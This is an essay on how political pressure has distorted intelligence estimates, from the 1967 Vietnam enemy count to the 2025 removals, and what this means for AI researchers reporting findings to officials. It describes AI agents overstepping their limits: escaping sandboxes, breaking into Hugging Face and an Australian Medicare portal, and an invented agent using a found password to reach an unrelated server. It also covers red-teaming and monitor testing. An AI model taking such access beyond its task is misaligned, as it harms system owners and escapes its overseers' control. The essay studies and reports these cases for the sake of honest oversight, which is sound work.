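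Pillar compares a judgement to a sliding lever that a slight push can move. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack. The analysts concluded, probably wrongly, that there had been one, and Congress then authorised the use of force. Pillar concedes that policy's influence on analysts is very hard to prove, because nobody can show what the same analysts would have written under a different policy.

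The influence also affects which drafts managers approve. Managers who expect an angry response question an unwelcome draft harder and send it back more often, so analysts learn not to write one. In 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, returned a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it, and McCone apologised to them when the original proved right.

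In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) argues that leaders press analysts to change unwelcome intelligence, rather than simply ignore it, when they have publicly committed to a contested policy. They then have to persuade other people, and agencies with access to secrets are unusually persuasive allies. Before that commitment, neglecting the intelligence is easier. Rovner treats neglect as one of three ways relations between leaders and intelligence agencies can break down, along with politicization and excessive harmony, in which neither side challenges the other's assumptions.

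Rovner tested this explanation on six cases from Vietnam, the Cold War and Iraq, and found that domestic politics explained politicization better than agency structure or the personalities involved. Six cases are few, but the explanation fits the best-documented dispute well.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 the CIA and the American military command in Saigon disagreed about the size of the enemy's forces. Harold Ford's official history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), describes the dispute. The command had barely studied the communists' part-time militias and had not changed its estimate of their size for over a year. The CIA's analysts had evidence from captured documents that these militias were far larger.

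| Date | Source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams, CIA analyst | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Agreement in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; no figure for militias |
| November 1967 | Published estimate | 188,000 to 208,000 regulars and guerrillas |
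| May 1968 | Military command | 280,000 to 330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000 to 600,000 |

The command had been telling reporters that the enemy was weakening. On 20 August its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington that counting the militias would raise the total from about 299,000 to at least 420,000. He expected the press to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion", so he wanted to leave the militias out. The colonel in charge of the command's count had already told a CIA analyst privately that he believed the figure of 500,000 but had to keep the count under 300,000.

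Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted a single agreed number. In September he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to get one. Carver cabled on 10 September that the command was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". The next day Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme and was close to President Johnson, told Carver that counting the militias would produce a "politically unacceptable total". Three days later Carver accepted the command's position, despite Adams's furious protests.

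Nobody has established whether Helms ordered Carver to concede. Komer and Adams said he did, but Carver denied it, Helms did not remember such an order, and Ford found no cable in the files. Helms did say in 1992 that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. He was also arguing with the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he may not have wanted another dispute. That would be a respectable reason to concede, and it shows how an honest official can decide that a particular truth isn't worth defending.

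The result was an estimate of 13 November, the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). Its opening conclusions gave 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, and described communist strength as declining. Much later in the document, it listed 75,000 to 85,000 political cadres and mentioned documents suggesting that the self-defence militia had about 150,000 members in early 1966. The estimate did not add these figures together, and a busy reader wouldn't have either. They come to between 413,000 and 443,000, very close to the total Abrams had wanted to avoid. The estimate did say that the militia had shrunk since 1966 and that the CIA could not estimate its current size.

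The command had a reasonable argument for excluding the militias, which were largely unarmed, included people of all ages, and served part-time near their homes. In a 1975 statement on Adams's charges, the CIA called the command's narrower definition a reasonable measure of the combat threat. The political scientist James Wirtz also sees the disagreement as one about who counted as a combatant. Edwin Moïse, a historian of the war, rejects that reading because military intelligence officers later testified that their superiors had pressed them to produce totals the officers did not believe. Daniel Graham, one of the command's chief defenders of the low figure, also admitted years later that "of course" he had not believed it.

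The officers' admissions are stronger evidence than the definitions. The command announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000, when it could have said that it was counting only combat troops and published a separate figure for the militias.

A week after the estimate, the American commander, General William Westmoreland, told the National Press Club that the enemy was "certainly losing". At the end of January 1968, communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in two days. They were defeated militarily, but the offensive destroyed the American public's confidence in official optimism. Johnson announced two months later that he would not run again.

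The low count made the command's claims hard to believe. The command said 77,000 attackers had taken part and 38,600 had died. At the usual ratio of three wounded for every two killed, that would mean 96,500 casualties, more than the entire attacking force. When a general told Johnson's senior advisers in March that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat, one of them, Arthur Goldberg, asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?"

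The shaped estimate was only one cause of the surprise. In November and December, CIA officers in Saigon predicted a major offensive, but most of the agency's analysts in Washington honestly disagreed. Carver forwarded the main warning to the White House with a note that it was not the CIA's considered view. Moïse thinks Johnson knew more about the disputed numbers than Adams's supporters assumed. If so, the estimate misled Congress and the public more than it misled the president.

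The White House also removed caveats that analysts had written. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Helms sent one but wrote in a cover note that it did not give a true picture. According to Ford, Rostow removed the note before giving Johnson the list.

### Lost caveats in the 2002 Iraq estimate

Caveats disappeared again in October 2002, when Congress was about to vote on war with Iraq. Senators had asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the agencies had about three weeks to write one. Warner describes the result as a cut-and-paste job from a dozen earlier publications. The agencies also issued a shorter public version that left out much of the nuance.

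In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the secret estimate of Iraq's weapons with the public version. In the secret estimate, the agencies conceded that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons before saying that Iraq probably had one. The public version included the conclusion but left out that admission, along with phrases such as "we judge" that marked statements as opinion. Iraq turned out to have no such stockpile.

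Scholars still disagree about how far political pressure caused the errors. Rovner (2012) blames a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. Pillar thinks analysts were discouraged from looking for other explanations of Saddam Hussein's behaviour because they knew what the administration wanted. But the agencies had given the Clinton administration much the same assessment in 2000, when nobody was promoting an invasion, and the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had coerced analysts. Pressure therefore explains the missing caveats and the lack of searching questions better than it explains the original mistake.

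### Shaping an estimate to prevent a war

Analysts can also distort a judgement because they fear what leaders would do with an accurate one. The clearest example concerns Sihanoukville, a port in officially neutral Cambodia. From 1965 to 1970 CIA economists argued that North Vietnam was not moving many weapons through the port, despite growing evidence that it was. In 1970 a new Cambodian government provided proof of the shipments.

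Warner cites Thomas Ahern, a CIA historian who interviewed surviving participants. Some had believed the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. Ahern concluded that these preferences reinforced an error that already had other causes.

The distortion didn't keep the war out of Cambodia. The United States began secretly bombing communist bases there in 1969 and sent in ground troops in 1970. The episode confirmed President Nixon's suspicion that CIA analysts slanted their reports to suit their own politics. He said anyone who did so deliberately should lose their job. Nixon now had some grounds for discounting those analysts' doubts the next time they questioned a reason for military action.

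Critics made a similar charge about the November 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. Its first sentence expressed high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, accused the analysts who wrote it of pursuing their own policy. Warner reports that President George W. Bush also wondered whether the analysts were trying to influence policy, or were overcorrecting for the mistake on Iraq. Bush later wrote that the estimate had made military action much harder to justify.

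The text was less reassuring than its opening sentence. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work, and did not include the enrichment that Iran openly described as civilian. Enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and Iran was continuing it. The opening paragraph also said, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping the option of building nuclear weapons open. According to the text, Iran could have enough enriched uranium for a bomb some time between 2010 and 2015.

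Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, the body that writes these estimates, rejected the charge. He said the halt came first because it was new, and the authors were writing for officials who already knew about the enrichment. They did not expect the estimate to be published. Bush decided to release the main findings because he expected them to leak.

Fingar's explanation is plausible, and no participant is known to have admitted a political motive, whereas some did over Sihanoukville. International inspectors concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had ended by late 2003. But even if the motive was innocent, the wording was a mistake, because the first sentence, though accurate, left the public with a false impression that a footnote could not correct. Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2008 that he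 would have changed the wording, since weapon design was probably the least significant part of the programme.

### The removals of 2025

In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's government controlled a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua. Trump had already publicly used the claim to justify a contested policy, deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law.

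Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, applied the pressure in writing, on dates given in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. On 24 March he told the council's chairman to "rethink" its February assessment. In the same email he conceded that Venezuela might not be directing the gang, according to Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025). On 3 April he asked for "some rewriting" so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump, as Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in the New York Times.

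The version of the council's assessment released in May after a public-records request still found no coordination between the government and the gang. Gabbard dismissed the two officials a week later. Her office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to AP, and told The Hill that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. New administrations often replace senior officials, and the accusation could be true, but nobody can check it without examples. Other analysts will have noticed the timing. Warner warned in 2019 that politicians can use the charge of politicization as a weapon in policy disputes.

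In June 2025, after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, a leaked assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the damage would delay Iran's nuclear programme by only months. President Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the sites. The agency had appropriately labelled its early assessment preliminary and low-confidence, but the leak still led to a political fight. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The reported reason was a loss of confidence in him, with no further explanation.

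### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

Officials can also censor themselves before new leaders take office. In October 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, helped run a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attacked AI systems to find weaknesses. Over two days they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found gaps in NIST's guidance on testing AI. NIST completed a report near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it.

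Wired reported in August 2025 that this was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Its sources were anonymous, and nobody described an order from the new administration. If they were right, holding them back was the kind of anticipation Pillar describes.

The fear had some basis. In a July 2025 plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its AI risk framework. But it also called for an event at which researchers would test AI systems for security flaws, much as they had the previous October, so the new leaders might have welcomed at least part of the report.

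### What carries over to AI researchers

Anticipation probably works at AI companies much as it does in government. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30% of runs. If the first run is reassuring, the team accepts it. If the first run is alarming, the team does a second and reports a problem only if that run confirms it. The chance of a report falls from 30% to 9%, although nobody has lied and asking for confirmation sounds responsible. The team can avoid this by deciding before the test how many runs to do and which results to report.

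The Vietnam dispute also shows how changing what is counted can mislead. A company could stop counting escapes that affect only its own computers and then announce that incidents had fallen by half. If it changes the definition, it should recalculate the earlier figures and print the number of excluded incidents next to the total. Important caveats belong in the sentence that people will quote, since an official can detach a cover note and reporters may not read a footnote.

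An AI researcher who fears overreaction should take the Sihanoukville case more seriously than the better-known Iraq case. The analysts who worked on Sihanoukville might have told themselves they were preventing a wider war. They didn't prevent it, and their agency lost some of the credibility it needed to argue against the next escalation.

The biggest difference between intelligence analysts and AI researchers is who employs them. Pillar traces politicization to analysts working for the leaders whose policies they assess, but government officials can't promote or fire researchers at a frontier developer. Distance from government therefore protects these researchers less than Kent's advice might suggest. They need distance from the people whose product launch depends on the result, which is an argument for outside evaluators.

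Rovner's explanation may apply to companies too. Once an executive has told customers that a model is safe, he or she has more reason to want the company's researchers to agree publicly. Government pressure can still reach researchers through their employer, especially if the company needs federal contracts or fears another order like the one against Fable 5. American law has required intelligence analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations since 1992, but researchers inside an AI company have no comparable law to appeal to.

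AI researchers have another advantage, which is that a different team can often repeat a test on a model, whereas nobody in 1967 could rerun the war to count the militias again. A second laboratory might expose a softened test result within days, while an analyst's unverifiable judgement about a foreign leader can stand for years. A researcher with an alarming result can also offer a sceptical official a repeated test, which is better than personal authority.

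Repeating a test helps only if the second team runs it often enough. If an agent escapes in one run out of 1,000, a team that tries 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing an escape. With 3,000 runs, the chance is about 95%. An official who hears that another team "could not reproduce" a rare escape should ask how many times the team ran the test.

Some findings are as hard to check as anything in intelligence. For example, nobody can repeat the sequence of events that led hundreds of agents to join the attack on Hugging Face, so officials depend on the company's records. If a test can be repeated, the company can give a government agency the test and access to the model along with the results, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

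## Writing the finding so that officials can use it

Even officials who could repeat a test will usually start with a written report, and many will read nothing else. A researcher can mislead them without writing anything false, for example by leaving out a test condition or by choosing "possible" where "likely" would be fairer.

In an invented example, a company gives an AI agent software-repair tasks in a sandbox and runs it 400 times. In 3 of those runs, without being told to, the agent finds a password, uses it to log in to a second company server unrelated to the task, and reads files there.

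### The parts of the report

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) are the rules for American intelligence analysts (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies). Analysts must put their main message first and keep information, assumptions and judgements apart. A report on an AI finding can do the same, with one sentence for the main message and then eight parts:

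1. What the team observed, with dates and the number of runs.
2. The conditions of the test, including the instructions and any safeguards that were off.
3. What the team infers, and the assumptions behind it.
4. How likely the inference is, and how good the evidence for it is.
5. Other explanations that fit the observations.
6. What would change the team's view.
7. What is still going on, such as continued use of the model.
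8. What officials could do, and what each option would cost.

The observations come first because they are the part least likely to change. OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face held up for only about five weeks, but the fact that they broke in did not change. If a report separates observations from explanations, a correction to one need not discredit the other.

In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes an officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country may extend it for long-range bases. The camera recorded the airfield, and strong evidence supports its military use. Perhaps nobody can know whether the country will extend it, because the country may not have decided yet. In the invented finding, the login corresponds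 to the airfield, the agent's purpose to its military use, and what the agent would do on a customer's network to the extension.

The list of options is the right place to raise a fear that officials will overreact. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to favour a policy, but expects them to cover factors that affect "opportunities for action". A researcher who thinks a ban would be a disaster can list the ban and describe the harm it would do. Officials can then check or reject that argument, which they can't do if the researcher has quietly used it to tone down the observations.

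### Test conditions and repeated runs

After the Hugging Face break-in, the AI researcher Stephen Casper asked four questions, which Arnold and Llerena summarise:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape?
- What prompts and incentives did the agents have?
- How did their safeguards and tools differ from those of public models?
- How much time and effort did it take to stop them?

The answers can make the same event look better or worse. Escaping a weak sandbox takes less hacking skill, but it reflects worse on the company. If the prompt pressed the agent hard to succeed, the behaviour may be rarer in ordinary use.

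In August, OpenAI answered part of the third question by saying that the internal model behind most of the break-in, which ran with reduced safeguards, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. An official might picture the public version of ChatGPT if told only that "OpenAI's models" broke into a company, or might conclude that there was no problem to solve if told only that safeguards were reduced.

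A test can encourage behaviour that its instructions don't ask for. ExploitGym told agents to hack, but it did not tell them to hack Hugging Face. In the invented case, suppose the team left the password within the agent's reach and set some tasks that the agent could not finish because a file was missing. Both facts belong in the report, even though they make the team look careless, because they help an official judge whether the agent would behave the same way elsewhere.

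The number of runs matters as much as the number of bad ones. Three in 400 is 0.75%, but a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.15% to 2.2%. Logins at that rate could fairly be called "rare", but if the company ran the agent 10,000 times a day on similar work with the same safeguards, it could expect 15 to 220 of them daily.

The team should also report results both with and without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead. They are mainly concerned with people misusing a model, so they judge a safeguard by whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The table gives the four possible combinations of results.

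| Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards | What officials can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows no dangerous ability | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even if users can remove the safeguards |
| Shows no dangerous ability | Complies | Perhaps safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Shows a dangerous ability | Refuses | Perhaps safe if the company keeps control of the model and protects it from theft |
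| Shows a dangerous ability | Complies | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

Company reports often left officials unable to tell whether a model had been tested with or without safeguards. When Meta released Llama 3.1, its public account of tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues could not tell which kind of test Meta had run. They thought OpenAI had done better with its o1 model because it published results for both.

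The same comparison works for uninstructed actions, but small numbers can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the three logins happened in 400 runs with a monitor switched off, and the team saw none in another 400 with it on. If the monitor made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three logins fell in the first set of runs. Zero in 400 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%, which is higher than the 0.75% the team saw without the monitor.

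### Probability and confidence

In March 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

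Kent and a colleague made a table that matched phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. Kent also wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility", because even a very unlikely event is possible, so the word conveys no odds. He would have kept "possible", without an adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

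Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this precision was bogus and that writers could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent admitted that they had a point, because many readers are poets too and won't notice the care a writer has taken. According to an editors' note, his efforts to quantify judgements did not prevail. But the problem he had found was real, and a survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

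American analysts now have to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven bands.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
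| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Even these words need the numbers beside them, because "almost certain" starts at 95% on this scale but started at 87% in Kent's table. An official who has seen neither will guess what the phrase means.

The bands also suit single events, such as an invasion, better than an agent's behaviour over thousands of runs. A rate of 0.75% per run falls below the lowest band, but an agent with that rate is almost certain to misbehave at least once in 1,000 runs. A report should give the rate per run as a number and use the bands for the chance of at least one incident over a stated period or number of runs.

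Confidence describes how good the evidence for a probability estimate is, not how likely the event is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A researcher might also give a 50% chance that an unfamiliar model will leave its sandbox, but with low confidence, because one more day of testing could move the estimate to 10% or 90%.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the US government's National Intelligence University, the rule followed complaints from senior officials who could not tell what the combination meant. In one of the paper's two invented examples, analysts have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which makes sense. In the other, they have low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, which is nonsense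 because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

Separate sentences did not end the confusion. NIU found that the same factors often determine both probability and confidence, that agencies defined the levels differently, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also asked whether the agencies should drop confidence levels. AI researchers can avoid much of this confusion by stating the reason for their confidence level. An official who reads "Our confidence is low because all three runs involved the same kind of task" knows what to ask for next.

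### Whether fear of overreaction may affect the wording

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists may let the consequences of a mistake influence their conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid doing so. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

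This can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Calling the model dangerous does less harm on average than calling it safe if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

A researcher who thinks missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm should call the model dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous passes 10%. Another, who fears that officials will overreact, might think the two mistakes are equally bad and wait until the probability passes 50%. If both estimate the probability at 30%, they will write opposite reports, and an official who sees only the word "dangerous" or "safe" cannot tell that they agree about the evidence.

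Under Rudner's argument, a researcher who fears overreaction can therefore demand more evidence before calling a model dangerous, but must also count the harm from missing a danger, which may be far larger.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so no single verdict would suit both uses. The scientist should give both the vet and the doctor the probability and let each decide.

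Under Jeffrey's approach, fear of overreaction should not affect a report's wording, but the approach may suit a researcher who has that fear. One official might request a company's logs if the chance of danger exceeds 5%, while another would ban the model only if it exceeds 60%. A report that puts the chance at 30% supports the request but not the ban. If the report had just called the model "dangerous", officials might have done both, and if it had said "safe", they might have done neither.

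Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

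The philosopher Heather Douglas sides with Rudner. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argues that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement to an earlier step, and that scientists make many such judgements long before they calculate anything. In a 1978 study, for example, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting too few tumours would lead to weak regulation, and too many to needless regulation. Maine used one industry-sponsored re-examination to weaken its water standards.

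AI researchers face this problem when they read transcripts. Suppose reviewers of the invented test agreed about three runs but disagreed about two more, in which the agent tried the password and then stopped. The rate is 0.75% without those two runs and 1.25% with them. A researcher worried about headlines could leave out the disputed runs in good conscience, and no one could detect that choice from later calculations, so the report should give both counts.

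Douglas lets consequences affect such choices, within limits. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she compares an expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. People can get hurt in the rush to escape, so the person should be reasonably sure before shouting but shouldn't wait too long. Her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* distinguishes two roles for values. In an indirect role, values help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In a direct role, they are themselves reasons for a decision. Science becomes politicized when values replace evidence as the direct reason for choosing a hypothesis.

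By that standard, the team may let fear of overreaction influence how it treats the two disputed runs, but not the three clear ones. The logs record the logins in those three, so there is no real doubt about them. Douglas also wants scientists to make their value judgements explicit, so that others can see why experts disagree.

Her position is weak here because it leaves the researcher to judge how bad an overreaction would be, although officials have a better claim to make that judgement. Jeffrey's approach gives more of the decision back to officials, and a researcher should follow it wherever the evidence supports a number. It can't remove every judgement, though. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report results. For example, a researcher who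 thinks the probability is about 55% has to choose between "roughly even chance" and "likely". Printing the number beside the word makes that choice matter less.

### Which details to leave out

Some details could help an attacker, such as working attack code, the exact prompt that got past a safeguard, or the location of an unfixed flaw. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that criminals could intercept such information and that its intended recipients could misuse it. Leaving these details out protects against both.

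Officials need to know the date, the number of runs, the safeguards in use, which systems the agent reached and whether the flaw is still open. They can usually do without the method. The details they need wouldn't help an attacker much, with the possible exception of whether the flaw is still open, and the report can disclose that without identifying the flaw.

Casper's first question is harder to answer safely, because a full account of how difficult an escape was may amount to instructions. A team can give a comparison instead, such as "a skilled person would need about two days". It can also let one qualified official inspect the full record. Kolt and colleagues call this differential disclosure and suggest that developers might share information about dangerous capabilities with only some parts of government. Bowen and colleagues likewise want companies to give government bodies the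 detailed methods and results that are unsafe to publish, so that someone can verify the companies' claims.

Learning that a model can do something may spur rivals, even if the report gives no details. But that fact is often the finding, so leaving it out would be withholding. The team can limit who receives the report instead.

Secrecy also shuts out people who could help. Arnold and Llerena point out that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. These people could ask them because OpenAI had published a summary. A report that only three officials may read gets no such help, so a team should write a version for wider circulation if it can do so safely.

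The team should declare and explain every omission, and state whether it affects the conclusions. Otherwise an official may assume there was nothing more to know, or discover the gap later and distrust the rest. Declaring omissions also lets the official challenge them. An official could easily accept that the attack code was left out because the flaw is still open, but could challenge a company that cited security to withhold the date on which its managers learned of the problem, because it would be hard to explain how that date helps an attacker.

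### One finding in three versions

An alarming report of the invented finding might read:

> Our AI agent used a password it was never meant to have and broke into another server. It did this repeatedly, and nobody told it to. We cannot rule out that it would do the same in a bank or a hospital.

A soothing report might read:

> Our agent stayed within its task in more than 99% of test runs. In a few runs with reduced safeguards, it used tools in unexpected ways. This did not happen with normal safeguards on, and no customer was affected.

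A team could defend nearly every word of both. A usable report takes longer to read:

> On 2–6 November, in 3 of 400 test runs with the monitor that blocks unexpected logins switched off, our agent found a password, used it to log in to a company server outside its task and read files. It changed nothing and reached no system outside the company. Reviewers disagreed about two more runs, which would raise the count to five. We do not yet know whether the agent would do this in ordinary work. It was repairing software, and in all three runs a file it needed was missing. Our instructions neither allowed nor forbade the use of other servers. In 400 more runs with the monitor on, the agent attempted no such login, but that is too few runs to show that the monitor works. We think the agent was looking for the missing file and will use whatever access it finds when a task is blocked. This assumes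 that its written reasoning reflects why it acted. The agent may instead have taken the password for a tool we had supplied, in which case the fault lies mainly in our test. On 16 November we will repeat the test and tell the agent to stay on the first server. If it still logs in to the second, we will reject that alternative explanation. Another 400 runs of the original test without the monitor are very likely (80–95%) to produce at least one such login. We have high confidence in this estimate because the conditions would be the same. The agent is also likely (55–80%) to do this at some point in a month of ordinary work without the monitor, but our confidence here is low because all three runs involved the same kind of task. Our staff use this model daily with the monitor on, and we have not yet searched the logs of that work. You could wait for our next report on 20 November, which requires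 no action now but leaves other companies unwarned. You could ask those companies to search their logs, which would take each a few days. You could also order us to stop using the model until the new test is finished, which would delay our work, including security repairs, by two weeks. We have left out where the agent found the password because other companies may store theirs the same way. This does not affect our conclusions, and your technical staff can see the full record at our office.

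The first estimate in part 4 comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is 0.75%, the chance of at least one login in 400 runs is 1 − 0.9925^400, or about 95%. Allowing for doubt about the true rate lowers that chance to a little over 90%.

The table shows what an official who read only one version would probably believe.

| Question | Alarming version | Soothing version | Usable version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
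| How often does it happen? | Often | Almost never | About once in 130 runs of this test |
| Did the agent knowingly break a rule? | Yes | No | Unclear, but a new test may help |
| Does the monitor work? | No | Yes | Perhaps, but 400 runs are too few to tell |
| Is it happening now? | Quite possibly, anywhere | No | Unknown until the company searches its logs |
| What should officials do? | Shut the model down | Nothing | Choose among three options with known costs |

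The alarming version misleads mainly by leaving out the number of runs, which was 400. "We cannot rule out" adds nothing, since it is true of even very unlikely events. The soothing version turns no logins in 400 runs into a claim that the behaviour "did not occur". A suspicious official may also assume that "a few" and "unexpected" hide something worse.

The usable version could still lead to an overreaction. A nervous official might read all of it and order the shutdown, but would at least know that this would delay security repairs. Others will read only the opening or hear a colleague quote it without the rest, as happened with the Iran estimate of 2007. The opening therefore gives the number of runs, the missing safeguard and the main doubt together.

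## When to tell, and whom

Even a well-written report is of little use if it arrives a month late or goes to an inbox that staff check once a day. Both happened when one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in 2026. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show how the delay occurred.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes spending figures through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI was training an internal model on research questions, without the full safeguards of its public products. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures,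 found a way into the non-public part of the service, and searched system information and source code for them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

The table draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which covers almost 100 pages of tabled emails and text messages. The entries on the signals directorate and the first call to OpenAI come from Guardian reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

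| Date (2026, Australian eastern time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff start checking whether the flaw is real |
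| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence and foreign signals intelligence |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have now heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

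Many accounts date the breach to 18 June, because early morning on 19 June in Sydney was still 18 June in the United States. Similarly, OpenAI sent its email on 9 September in California, when it was already 10 September in Sydney. The often-quoted delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's internal record, and 29 passed between that record and the email.

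OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach, and found it only because it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then withheld the finding for 29 days by delaying disclosure. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

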